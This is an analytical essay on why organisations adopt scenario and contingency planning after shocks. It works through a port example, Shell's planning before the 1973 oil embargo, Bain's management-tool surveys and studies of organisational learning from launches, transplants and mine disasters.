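# Why organisations adopt scenario and contingency planning after a shock, and how AI developers have done so

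## What scenario and contingency planning are

Scenario planning is a way for an organisation to prepare for a future it cannot predict. Its managers write a few contrasting accounts of how the world around them might change and test their decisions against each one. Contingency planning is narrower. Managers pick one event that would hurt them, such as a fire or the loss of a supplier, and decide beforehand who will do what if it happens. Companies, armies and governments use both methods. In July 2026, for instance, the UK's Government Office for Science set out five ways AI might develop by 2030, from slower progress than expected to a take-off, so that officials could test their policies against them (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026).

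Scenario planning dates from the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, began to use it, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Many people credit it to Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at RAND, according to *Scenario planning*, by the research institute SRI. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

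Much of the interest in scenario and contingency planning comes after a shock. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) observed that demand rose after economic, political and natural upheavals had caught organisations off guard. It is hard to establish why an organisation would start planning only after an event has hurt it, and whether the planning then helps, partly because people use the same terms for different things.

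### The terms, on one example

Suppose a port depends on container ships from a single route, which runs through a canal a thousand miles away.

The port's analysts expect traffic to grow by 3% a year. This is a forecast, a statement of what someone expects to happen, usually given as a single path or number. The analysts can vary their assumptions to produce a high, a middle and a low figure, but even the low figure is based on ships still coming through the canal. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) points out in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), its manual for civil servants, that forecasting models rest on a fixed view of how the whole system works. They become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes.

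A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, not a forecast. In one possible scenario for the port, a war closes the canal for two years and shipping lines send their vessels the long way round. They drop the smaller ports from their timetables to save time, and by the time the canal reopens, the port's old customers have signed contracts elsewhere. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected researchers' definitions and found more agreement than the field's reputation suggests: a scenario is a plausible story about the future and forces outside the organisation, and it belongs to a set of alternatives. EFRAG's definition of a *Scenario*, written for European company reporting, explicitly distinguishes it from a forecast.

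A contingency plan is a prepared set of actions for one specified event, with someone authorised to start them. For example, if the canal closes for more than five days, the harbour master may hire a rail shuttle from the next port along the coast and draw on an emergency credit line without waiting for the board to meet. The five-day closure is a trigger, which is an observation named in advance that starts a planned action. The consultancy Bain puts scenario and contingency planning under one heading but distinguishes them in much the same way, associating the first with several alternative futures and the second with the effects of a sudden disruption.

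A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which people talk through their decisions as an invented crisis unfolds. For example, a harbour master, a finance director and a manager from the rail company might sit in a room while a facilitator tells them that a ship has run aground in the canal and, half an hour later, that the salvage will take three weeks. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a tabletop exercise as one in which people with duties under a plan discuss those duties in order to check the plan. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021), from CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, says that equipment stays where it is, and lists getting to know the other organisations among the benefits. An exercise of this kind might reveal that the contract for the rail shuttle lapsed last spring, but it could not show whether the shuttle would run on time.

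### The method, step by step

*The Current State of Scenario Development* (2007) counted more than two dozen techniques for building scenarios. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (2005), by Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, repeats another writer's complaint of "methodological chaos". In practice, a two-by-two matrix dominates, and GO-Science describes it in enough detail for the port to follow.

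The managers begin with the decision they must make, which is a choice between two building projects. One is a single large terminal designed for the biggest ships on the canal route. The other is a smaller terminal, built in stages, with a rail link and berths that also suit ships from elsewhere. GO-Science recommends looking ahead at least five years and generally ten to twenty, and the managers choose fifteen.

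Next they list the driving forces, which are things outside the port that could change how the decision turns out. A checklist of headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal, environmental) keeps them from listing only what they already worry about. They write down larger ships, tension along the canal, the growth of trade, stricter emissions rules, and a rival port to the south. Then they place each force on a chart according to how much it matters and how sure they are of its course. Ships will almost certainly keep getting larger, so the port should simply plan for that. They focus on the forces that matter a great deal and whose course is uncertain. GO-Science calls these critical uncertainties and suggests starting with at least ten.

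The managers then choose two of these uncertainties, which should be independent of each other. If trade always collapsed when the canal closed, there would be no point in considering a future with a closed canal and growing trade. The port's managers settle on whether the canal stays open and whether trade in their region grows. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures. The managers name each future and write a short account of what customers, rivals and shipping lines would do in it. GO-Science warns them not to reserve the attractive name for the future they would like.

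The next step is to test each option in each future. The figures below are invented and show the port's profit or loss over fifteen years, in millions of dollars.

| | Canal open, trade grows | Canal open, trade flat | Canal closed, trade grows | Canal closed, trade flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large terminal | +200 | +30 | −120 | −180 |
| Staged terminal | +110 | +40 | +50 | 0 |

The first column shows the forecast future. A board that plans only for that future will build the large terminal, which does better than the staged terminal by 90 million if the forecast is right. In the other three futures the staged terminal does better, by 10, 170 and 180 million.

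If the expected future has probability *p* and the other three futures split the rest equally, the large terminal earns 200*p* − 90(1 − *p*) on average, since its three other results average a loss of 90. The staged terminal earns 110*p* + 30(1 − *p*). The large terminal is therefore the better bet only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the expected future has a probability of 50%, it is three times as likely as any other, but the large terminal is worth 55 million on average and the staged one 70 million. The board would then make the worse choice by building the large terminal, even though its analysts had correctly identified the most likely future.

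Nearly all of the difference comes from the two columns in which the canal is closed, so the example does not prove that caution is better in general. If the managers were certain that the canal would stay open and doubted only the growth of trade, the large terminal would be the better choice once the chance of growth passed 10%. A real board would therefore argue about how likely the canal is to close, and about the losses of 120 and 180 million, which have to be estimated.

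Many scenario planners would object to the probabilities. Ramírez and colleagues hold that nobody can assign precise ones in turbulent conditions, and they ask only that a scenario be plausible, challenging and useful. GO-Science has the group mark each option as robust, redundant or in need of modification in each future, without any arithmetic. Planners can also compare the options by how much worse off each could leave the port than the other would have. The large terminal could leave it 180 million worse off and the staged terminal at most 90 million, so by this measure the staged terminal is still the better choice. Without probabilities, though, a far-fetched future carries as much weight in the discussion as a serious one.

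The test also sorts the options. Under GO-Science's scheme, a measure that works in every future can go ahead (dredging the harbour entrance might be one), a measure that works in none goes back for revision, and one that works only in some can become a contingency plan. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) adds a way to avoid committing fully at the start. If a factory would be a good investment in a growing economy but a bad one in a recession, the company can build it in stages, or sign contracts that let it pass on spare capacity. Either way, it pays a little to keep the larger option open. The port could likewise buy the land for the large terminal and leave it empty.

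Last, the managers decide which signs to watch for. A useful sign comes early. Schoemaker and Phadnis give the example of rainfall high on a mountain, which people in the valley can use to predict a flood before it reaches them. The port might follow the price of insuring a ship through the canal. If that price doubles and stays that high for a month, the directors halt the next stage of building and open talks with shipping lines that use other routes. This makes the sign a trigger. Without such a rule, the scenarios tend not to lead to action.

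### Shocks that an organisation ignored

A shock is a sudden event that makes an organisation's working assumptions false. Shocks differ in how much the organisation could have known beforehand. For a port that depends on a canal, the shock could be a geological fault that opens under the canal. If no survey had found the fault, nobody at the port can be blamed for having no plan. The shock could also be a ship that runs aground and blocks the canal. Anyone with a chart could have seen how narrow the canal was, but the port's managers never asked what they would do if it were blocked. In a third case, worn lock gates fail after the canal's engineers had written to every port on the route about them, and the port's director had filed the letter without acting on it.

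Warnings of this last sort have long been dismissed. In *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995), Paul Schoemaker recalls that when Brigadier General Billy Mitchell proposed early in the twentieth century that aeroplanes could sink battleships with bombs, the US Secretary of War offered to stand on the bridge of a battleship while Mitchell tried to sink it. Thirty years later, Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a quieter form of dismissal, wilful blindness, in which people half-consciously suppress or distort an alarming signal because they do not want to face what it means.

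The grounded ship and the worn gates matter here because both are ignored shocks, meaning that the organisation had been warned of that kind of shock, or could have foreseen it, and had not planned for it. A shock that nobody could have foreseen may also lead to a burst of planning, but in that case it is clear why the organisation did not plan sooner.

The boundary is less firm than the port example suggests. Schoemaker and Phadnis suspect that a full study of the stray signals might have given timely warning of the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, even though it surprised Shell, the Pentagon and Mikhail Gorbachev. But Schoemaker also cautions that events seem more predictable afterwards than they were at the time, so a dated written warning is better evidence that an event was foreseeable than anyone's later sense that it was obvious. Even dated warnings should be treated with some care,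 since an organisation may receive hundreds a year and most come to nothing.

### Having a plan, using it, and benefiting from it

After a shock, an organisation may announce that it now does scenario planning but never consult the documents, or consult them and decide no better than before. Writers on the subject often conflate announcing scenario planning, having the documents, using them and making better decisions as a result, but each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

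Documents are the easiest evidence of scenario planning to find. In a 2026 study summarised by Chermack and colleagues, Belinda Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies on their climate scenarios. Most of the companies gave little detail on how they had built the scenarios or how the results had informed strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. The researchers use the term "box-ticking". A broader term is symbolic adoption, which means taking up a practice in documents and announcements without changing decisions. Public reports cannot fully prove symbolic adoption, because a company may use its scenarios without reporting how. It can also happen in good faith. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a city water utility whose planners made a serious effort to produce a varied set of scenarios, but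 most of the operational managers did not know what to do with them.

To show that an organisation used its scenarios, one has to find a decision they changed. Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, is a fairly clear example. After five profit warnings in two years, about 25 of its executives developed three scenarios for 2040, and management then rejected any investment proposal that did not take account of all three. Ramírez and colleagues, who report this, are not disinterested, since some of them helped run the programme and Churchhouse was a Rolls-Royce director. The rule is specific evidence that the scenarios affected decisions, but it does not show that the company chose better investments.

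Scenarios can also influence an organisation after its leaders reject them. At a 2006 retreat, leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios in which commercial spaceflight mattered, because many of the leaders thought it unrealistic. In another study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, Steven González and Loizos Heracleous nonetheless trace later partnerships with industry to the discussions that the scenarios had started. González had worked at NASA for more than three decades, so he knew the organisation well but may have judged the exercise generously.

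The benefit of scenario planning is the hardest thing to establish. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) retells the story of a credit union that, much like the port, was in a vulnerable position because it had a single corporate sponsor, the energy company Enron. Its managers considered scenarios, reduced their dependence on Enron, and survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. But in that case the danger did arrive, and stories of organisations that prepared for a collapse that never came are seldom told. GO-Science concedes that it is hard to prove the effect of such work afterwards, and one outcome, good or bad, shows very little about whether a decision was sound. If the port builds the staged terminal and the canal stays open and trade grows, it will end up 90 million dollars poorer than a rival that trusted the forecast, and its directors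 will have to defend a decision that was sound when they made it.

There are three competing explanations for why organisations turn to planning after a shock whose risk they had ignored. The first is that they learn from the event, which proves their assumptions wrong, and plan so that they can make better decisions next time. The second is that they plan to satisfy regulators, investors or the public, who want to see a response. The third is that they resist the lesson because the people in charge defend their existing strategy and standing, so planning comes late, covers little beyond the event that has just happened, or fades once the alarm has passed.

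## When organisations have taken up scenario planning

Royal Dutch Shell, the best-known adopter of scenario planning, was building scenarios by 1971, two years before the shock of the Arab oil embargo in October 1973. The evidence that other companies adopted the method after a shock comes mainly from surveys, especially a series that the consultancy Bain has run since 1993. Bain recorded a sharp rise in scenario planning after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but more than half of that rise disappears after adjusting for how many other management techniques executives reported using that year.

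### Shell before the oil embargo

*Scenarios* (1985) is the fullest account of Shell's scenario planning, written by Pierre Wack, the economist who ran it between 1971 and 1981. It starts with the planning system that Shell introduced in 1965, which looked six years ahead and assumed that the future would resemble the past. Six years was too short for a company that might need five years to bring a new facility into service and fifteen to pay it off. Shell therefore commissioned studies of its business in the year 2000, and then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. Both exercises led to the conclusion that the world, which had long had more oil than it needed, would soon run out of spare capacity, and that the Gulf states would then have good reason to limit production and let the price rise.

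While working for Shell's French company, Wack and his colleagues tried an approach they had taken from Herman Kahn. They picked two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, and combined them to get four scenarios, just as the managers of the port did. Wack found that this gave little help with decisions, because the obvious strategies for the four scenarios contradicted one another. But the planners did learn to separate what was uncertain from what events had already settled.

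In 1971 Shell tried scenarios for the whole group and kept the old system running alongside. The planners showed top management four futures: one without surprises, one in which the oil-producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel, one with slow economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Management took no action. Wack thought this was because the scenarios set out the uncertainties but included no means of judging them. He did not blame timidity, since the same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they had geological theory and comparable sites to reason from.

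For the next set, in September 1972, the planners worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump as much as its customers hoped. Indonesia needed the money but did not have enough oil. No country had plenty of both oil and uses for the income, so the planners concluded that supply would fall short. In one family of scenarios, the disruption came in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their terms. A second family set out what a manager would have to believe to expect business as usual. In the "three miracles" scenario, oil companies found huge reserves in every region at once, the producing countries emptied those reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident interrupted supply.

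This time top management paid attention, and extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies. The planners thought they had also won over many lower-level managers, but over the following months they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. They produced another set in 1973, designed to change how managers pictured their business, and Shell recommended scenario planning throughout the group. Wack writes that the embargo then convinced any managers who still had doubts.

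Shell therefore already had scenario planning before the shock, but the shock convinced managers who had seen the scenarios and carried on as before. Governments were even slower to respond. Shell's planners had warned the main oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption, and the planners came away expecting those governments to react only after it had happened.

Schoemaker and Phadnis write that Shell's first scenarios, from about 1970, "were ignored" because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough of the company's leaders. Wack also says that the first set led to no action, but in his account it did reach top management, and he blames its design. The accounts also differ on how much the early scenarios foresaw. Schoemaker and Phadnis credit one of them with anticipating the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The closest match in Wack's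 description of the first set is a tripling of the producers' tax, which is only part of the price, and the planners expected it in 1975. Neither account is disinterested, since Wack was describing his own work twelve years later and Schoemaker has founded a company that specialises in scenario planning.

Shell's planners described a disruption of this kind in advance, though they were about two years out on the timing, and some of the company had begun to prepare. Wack adds that giving its national companies more freedom to make decisions helped Shell adjust faster to the turbulence that followed. According to the introduction to his article, Shell also sold surplus oil in 1981, before a glut brought prices down, while other companies were stockpiling. But Wack does not compare Shell's investments or profits with those of its rivals, so his account cannot show that Shell did better because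 of its scenarios.

### The spread after 1973

Other companies had their own reasons to look for an alternative to forecasts. Wack points out that forecasting had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s. He cites a panel of business executives who, at the start of the 1970s, expected the decade to bring inflation of nearly 4.5% a year and no recession much worse than the mild one of 1960–61. Professional forecasters initially missed the recession that followed the embargo, and then misjudged how severe it was.

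Robert Linneman and Harold Klein surveyed large US firms on their use of scenarios, and Pentti Malaska and colleagues surveyed European companies. A count of users taken after the 1973 oil embargo cannot show how many started before it or because of it. Robert Grant's 2003 study examined the oil industry, which the embargo hit most directly, but it covered only eight majors, too few to give a rate of adoption.

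It is also unclear what the firms in such surveys were doing. By 1985 Wack was complaining that most scenarios only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of either $20 or $40 a barrel in ten years' time. By the definitions used here, that is a forecast with a high and a low figure, but a planner who had produced one could truthfully have told a researcher that the company used scenarios. Wack also expected many of his readers to say that they had tried scenarios and disliked them, which suggests that some firms that adopted scenarios in those years later gave them up.

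### The jump after September 2001

Bain's series is the longest run of figures. Since 1993 the firm has asked executives around the world which of about 25 popular management tools their companies use. For the survey covering 2006, Bain posted questionnaires to senior executives and ran the survey online as well, and 1,221 people completed it. Rigby and Bilodeau (2007), in *Management Tools and Trends 2007*, set out the results of that survey and of the ten before it. (Darrell Rigby, a Bain partner, founded the series.)

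In 1993, 38% of respondents to Bain's survey said their companies used what Bain calls scenario and contingency planning. The share gradually fell to 28% in 1999, then rose to 35% in 2000. It reached 70% in 2002, in the first survey after the September 11 attacks. Bain described this increase in the Harvard Business Review as an "abrupt and sustained surge" and linked it to growing concern with uncertainty.

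However, respondents in 2002 also reported using far more tools overall, an average of 16.1 per company against 10.4 in 2000. Dividing each average by 25, the number of tools on the list, gives the share of companies using a typical tool, a rough benchmark for scenario planning. The table below gives this share for selected years and adds two later surveys, from *Management Tools and Trends 2009* (Rigby and Bilodeau, 2009) and *Management Tools & Trends 2011* (Rigby and Bilodeau, 2011).

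| Year | Companies using scenario and contingency planning | Average number of tools used | Companies using a typical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 38% | 11.8 | 47% |
| 1999 | 28% | 10.7 | 43% |
| 2000 | 35% | 10.4 | 42% |
| 2002 | 70% | 16.1 | 64% |
| 2004 | 54% | 13.4 | 54% |
| 2006 | 69% | 15.3 | 61% |
| 2008 | 42% | 10.6 | 42% |
| 2010 | 30% | about 10 | 40% |

Between 2000 and 2002, the use of a typical tool rose by about 23 percentage points, while the use of scenario planning rose by 35. The difference of 12 points, about a third of the rise, is particular to scenario planning. If we assume instead that each tool should have grown in proportion to the total, scenario planning would have reached 54%, which leaves 16 points, a little under half of the rise. Under either assumption, scenario planning grew more than the general rise in tool use explains, but this extra growth was much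 smaller than a doubling.

Rigby and Bilodeau give percentages for both 2000 and 2002 for fifteen tools, and all fifteen rose. Customer relationship management (collecting data on customers to sell to them better) started from the same 35% as scenario planning and reached 78%. Knowledge management rose from 32% to 62%. Terrorism is unlikely to have caused either increase. Bain did no survey in 2001, so the period between the two surveys includes a recession and the collapse of many internet companies as well as the attacks.

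Some of the swings probably reflect who answered. In its survey for 2006, Bain calculated that 2% of respondents' companies had used scenario planning at some point in the previous five years but had stopped by 2006. Yet reported use fell from 70% in 2002 to 54% in 2004. If the same companies had answered each time, at least 16% of them would have dropped scenario planning by 2004, and nearly all of those would have resumed it by 2006. It is more likely that different companies answered each time, or that executives' memories are poor. The mix of countries also affects the figures. Rigby and Bilodeau note that 348 of the respondents for 2006 were in China, where only 55% of companies used scenario planning. Without them, the figure for that year would be about 75% instead of 69%.

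Bain also counted "users" broadly. It defined the tool as raising and testing "what-if" scenarios, listed crisis management and disaster recovery as related topics, and included use "on a limited or trial basis". An executive whose company had bought back-up computers and spent an afternoon discussing the loss of its headquarters could fairly have ticked the same box as an executive at Shell. Satisfaction was higher among respondents whose companies had made a major effort (4.23 out of 5) than among those whose companies had made a limited one (3.54).

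Bain also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on strategy, and its public statements were more positive than its data. Six years after the attacks, Rigby wrote in Forbes that satisfaction with scenario planning had been climbing steadily, but the scores in Bain's own table were 3.90 in 1999, 3.81 in 2002, 3.90 in 2004 and 3.78 in 2006. Its rank among the 25 tools did improve, but between 2004 and 2006 it rose only because satisfaction with the others fell further. Rigby was more careful about the causes of adoption, naming the attacks and Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, as one of three reasons, along with companies' growing experience of the method and improvements in the method itself.

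Hurricane Katrina may have contributed more to the use of scenario planning than it usually gets credit for. Scenario planning's highest rank among the tools in the survey was joint eighth by use, in 2006. It had ranked 16th in 2000, 12th in 2002 and 15th in 2004. The recovery in 2006 could be due to a second disaster or to four more years of practice, and the survey results don't distinguish between them.

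### The financial crisis and later shocks

Use of scenario and contingency planning fell after the financial crisis of 2008 rather than jumping again, so shocks do not reliably make companies plan. Bain surveyed 1,430 executives in January 2009 about what their companies had done in 2008, and 42% said that they had used scenario and contingency planning, down from 69% two years earlier. The worst of the crisis came late in 2008, which left little time to respond that year, but the figure was even lower, at 30%, when Bain surveyed 1,230 executives about 2010. The total number of tools in use had also dropped, but by less. Scenario planning went from 8 points above the typical tool in 2006 to 10 points below it in 2010.

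Rigby and Bilodeau attribute the general decline to companies cutting back on almost everything in hard times, including management tools. This may well be right about 2008, when the executives in Bain's survey were turning to layoffs and other ways of reducing costs. It does not explain 2002, when executives reported using more tools than in any other year of the series, even though many economies were still suffering from what Rigby and Bilodeau call the "painful 2001 recession". The kind of shock may matter. The attacks of 2001 made managers think about losing buildings, staff and transport, which contingency plans address directly. The financial crisis threatened companies' income, and a workshop about the future is an easy expense to cut. This is a guess from two cases, however, and the odd results for 2002 weaken one of them.

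In the survey for 2010, 65% of executives expected their companies to use scenario planning in 2011, more than twice the share that were using it. Four years earlier, 76% had expected to use it in 2007, but by 2008 only 42% did. Rigby and Bilodeau acknowledge that executives consistently predict larger increases than those that follow. In *Management Tools & Trends 2015* (Rigby and Bilodeau, 2015), scenario planning had the largest expected increase of any tool, at 42 percentage points, but use in 2014 appears to have been only about 15% to 20% in each region. A survey taken after a shock may therefore reach some companies after their managers have decided to plan but before they have done so.

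Surveys suggest that companies can also be well aware of a specific danger for years without using scenario and contingency planning to prepare for it. In *Management Tools & Trends 2013* (Rigby and Bilodeau, 2013), half of 1,208 executives said they were very concerned about what a cyber attack could do to their business. By the following survey, the share had risen to 55%, several times the share whose companies used scenario and contingency planning. Some of those companies will have prepared for a cyber attack under another heading, such as IT security, so the gap overstates how unprepared they were.

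The evidence is much weaker for the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the US tariffs of 2025. Bain surveyed more than 1,000 executives in December 2022, when the pandemic, the war and high inflation were all in the news. The firm was somewhat surprised to find them as positive as any group in the survey's thirty years (*Management Tools and Trends 2023*, Bain & Company, 2023). Events that look like shocks to outsiders evidently do not always alarm the people who would have to commission the planning.

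Recent figures from finance departments are much higher than Bain's 15% to 20%, but the two are hard to compare. *Volatility as the New Normal*, by BARC, an analyst firm that studies planning software, cites the firm's own trend report for 2026, in which nearly every company surveyed was building scenario planning into its forecasts. Rerunning a budget with a higher tariff is useful, but it changes one input to a forecast and doesn't require imagining a different world. Software has made such reruns easy, so they could have become nearly universal without any shock. Linking their spread to the tariffs would require answers to the same survey question from before 2025.

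### Which organisations take it up

Large companies are more likely to use scenario and contingency planning. In 2006, 79% of companies with annual revenue of $2 billion or more used it, compared with 74% of medium-sized companies and 63% of those with less than $600 million. Much of the 16-point gap between large and small companies arises because large companies use most of the tools on Bain's list more, with a typical difference of about 10 points. Large companies have staff to spare for the work, and they may also have more sites and suppliers that could fail.

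Differences between industries are more informative. Health care companies were among the heaviest users of scenario planning in 2006, but they were heavy users of tools in general. Companies in transport, energy and gas used slightly fewer tools than average (15.1 against 15.3) but were also near the top for scenario planning, so their managers seem to have wanted this method in particular. Wack's account of Shell suggests the reason may be that these companies pay for ships, pipelines and power stations long before they know what demand will be. A forecast for next year is little help in deciding whether to invest in a facility that takes five years to build and fifteen to pay off. Bain did not ask respondents how far ahead their companies planned, so the evidence for a link with long planning horizons comes from Shell's history and the kind of business these companies are in.

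One would also expect companies close to a shock to plan more than companies that only read about it, and individual cases fit this. The New York Board of Trade, whose trading floor was in the World Trade Center, decided to build a second one in 1993, the year the center was first bombed. Rigby's main example in Forbes is Enterprise Rent-A-Car. In September 2001 its customers wanted to rent cars one way to get home, and the company struggled because it then rented cars only for round trips. After Katrina four years later, 24 of its sites were damaged or under water, but it began moving some 11,000 vehicles into the area and handled more than 1,000 one-way returns through Houston. The company seems to have learned from one emergency how to handle another, but Rigby does not describe any plan it wrote in between, so its staff may simply have remembered what went wrong the first time.

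The effect of closeness is hard to find when regions are compared. In 2006 the figure was 72% in North America, 74% in Europe, 72% in Latin America and 86% in Asia-Pacific countries other than China, the highest anywhere. If the attacks of 2001 had driven companies to plan, North America should have been ahead. North American companies may have led in 2002, and the others may have caught up by 2006. Executives everywhere may also have been responding to something they had in common, such as business magazines, consultants or the growth of international trade.

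The surveys cannot settle this, because nobody asked the executives why their companies had started planning. An executive could have given the same answer whether the company had changed its view of the future, its board wanted something to show investors, or it had held a single workshop and gone back to its old plan. Bain also did not publish results that follow the same companies from one survey to the next, so the data don't show whether the companies that planned in 2002 were the ones the attacks had hurt. A better test would compare companies hit by a shock with similar companies that were not, starting before the shock. In one company, Shell, most of the conviction came after the planning had begun.

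## The view that organisations learn from shocks

The simplest explanation for planning after a shock is that managers learned from the shock. They had thought the danger too small to prepare for, the event gave them reason to think otherwise, and so they made a plan. If this is right, it can be sensible for a company to have no plan before the shock and to write one afterwards.

### Search after failure

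The best-known account of how organisations learn comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, people in an organisation mostly follow routines (rules, procedures, strategies and shared beliefs) and keep to them as long as results meet a target. According to *Performance Feedback Theory*, the target may be based on the organisation's past results, its peers' results or its earlier targets. When results fall short, managers search for a new routine, considering alternatives one at a time and stopping at the first that seems good enough.

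This helps to explain why a shock can prompt planning when an earlier warning did not. When the port's director filed the letter about the worn lock gates, the port was still meeting its profit target, so he had no reason to search for a response. After the gates failed and the ships stopped coming, he would start to search, and might find contingency planning. Rolls-Royce fits this pattern, having turned to scenarios after a run of profit warnings.

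*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of the research that followed, adds a reason why the old routine lasts so long. People get better at whatever they practise. A planning department that has refined its forecasts for twenty years will do them well, and its first scenarios will look clumsy by comparison. It therefore goes back to forecasting and never practises scenarios enough to find out whether they are better. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. They note that an inferior routine is less likely to survive when the alternative is much better. A shock that ruins the forecast can make a large difference between the two visible.

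The theory is better at explaining why managers search than what they find. The port's director could also buy insurance, replace the harbour master or lower the profit target. And if managers stop at the first remedy that seems good enough, they are more likely to write a contingency plan for broken lock gates than to spend months on scenarios for the next fifteen years. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the use of scenario planning in Bain's surveys fell during the financial crisis of 2008, when results were below target almost everywhere. One possible explanation is that managers judge results against more than one reference point. Zeijen et al. (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, distinguish the target from a survival point. Managers who fear that their company will not last the year may look for cash before they consider scenario planning.

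### When one shock is enough

An example with invented figures shows when a shock should change a decision. Suppose a contingency plan costs $1 million a year to maintain and would cut the loss from a particular shock from $100 million to $70 million. The plan saves $30 million if the shock comes, so it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the shock is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. Two companies put the chance at 1%. On that estimate, the plan would save an average of $300,000 a year and cost $1 million, so neither has one.

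The companies differ in how firmly they hold their belief. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), represents a belief about an unknown chance as if the believer had already seen *a* shocks and *b* quiet years. The average estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The first company's belief is Beta(1, 99), equivalent to 100 years of records. The second company's is Beta(0.2, 19.8), which has the same average but is equivalent to only 20 years. Each further year adds one to *a* if the shock comes and one to *b* if it does not. Suppose the shock now hits both companies.

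| | Firmly held belief | Weakly held belief |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the shock | 1/100 = 1.0% | 0.2/20 = 1.0% |
| Estimate after one shock | 2/101 = 2.0% | 1.2/21 = 5.7% |
| Average yearly saving from the plan after the shock | $0.6 million | $1.7 million |
| Estimate after 15 further quiet years | 2/116 = 1.7% | 1.2/36 = 3.3% |

The second company adopts the plan and the first does not, although both have reasoned correctly from the same event. The first would need three shocks in three years before the plan was worth its cost. The second also becomes less convinced over time. After fifteen years without a shock, the plan only breaks even, and after a sixteenth it becomes a loss.

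Failure to plan after a shock does not prove that managers are resisting the lesson. The first company has just lost 100 million and still has no plan, but its managers may have good reason for their confidence, such as long records from similar businesses. A single event cannot show which company started from the better belief, and more data of the same kind will not always help. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that nobody can learn the probability of rare events from a sample without further assumptions about how such events are distributed (*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, 2019).

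The example is less favourable to organisations that had been warned. A letter from the canal's engineers is also evidence, and a director who held his belief weakly should have changed it somewhat after reading the letter. Honest learning can explain why managers ignored a warning only if the warning gave them little information at the time. This is plausible if the warning was one of hundreds, but much less so if it was specific and came from the people who maintained the gates.

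### Evidence from launches, mines and drug companies

Researchers have tested whether organisations learn from disasters by studying industries where failures are common enough to count and hard to hide. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) related the outcome of each orbital launch worldwide between 1957 and 2004 to the number of previous successes and failures of the organisation responsible. They found that organisations learned more from their failures than from their successes. Lessons from success also faded sooner, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

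The method behind this apparently strong support for the learning view is open to doubt. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which lists the launch study among its examples, used random data to test the usual approach to such research. Each simulated organisation made 1,000 attempts, all with the same 1% chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. Yet the standard regression indicated far more often than it should have that past failures made the next one less likely.

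One cause is the way launches are counted. Suppose we group an organisation's launches by how many failures came before them. The first group ends with the first failure, the second with the second failure, and so on, so every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes followed by a failure. Within a group, failure always comes after successes have accumulated, so the regression associates successes with a higher risk of failure. Because the overall failure rate never changed, it then has to associate failures with a lower risk.

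The article also examined liver transplants in the United States. The standard method appeared to show strong learning, but it gave an effect about twice as large on random data. A safer comparison, using about 111,600 operations, was based only on whether the previous patient at the same centre had died within a day. When that had happened, the next patient was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day, on a base of a little over 1%. This is no sign of learning, but centres had little time to learn, since operations were about nine days apart on average, and one death in surgery is a smaller event for a hospital than an exploded rocket is for a launch company. The article does not claim to refute earlier studies, whose additional controls may have reduced the problem. Still, the launch result deserves only modest weight until someone repeats it with a method that passes the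 test on random data.

In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) examined whether coal mines became safer after a disaster, using federal records of 938 fatal accidents in a sample of 20,864 US mines from 1983 to 2006. According to a summary by his university, BYU, the likelihood of another fatal accident at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years after the first. The effect then faded, and by about the fifth year the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the likelihood of a fatal one by 7%, for a single year.

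The 85% figure is probably based on very few repeat accidents. Madsen estimates that any given mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. At that rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would be followed by another at the same mine within two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. The mines that had accidents were probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the real numbers will be higher, but the estimate could easily be quite inaccurate.

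The mining study also provides the clearest evidence that organisations learn from other firms' disasters. A fatal accident at one mine reduced the likelihood of another at any US mine by about 2.5% to 3%. The sample averages 39 fatal accidents a year, so the reduction is about one accident a year, which is a lot to credit to a single event in an industry that already had dozens to learn from. BYU adds that the effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after the accident, probably because of tighter regulation. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect compliance rather than learning.

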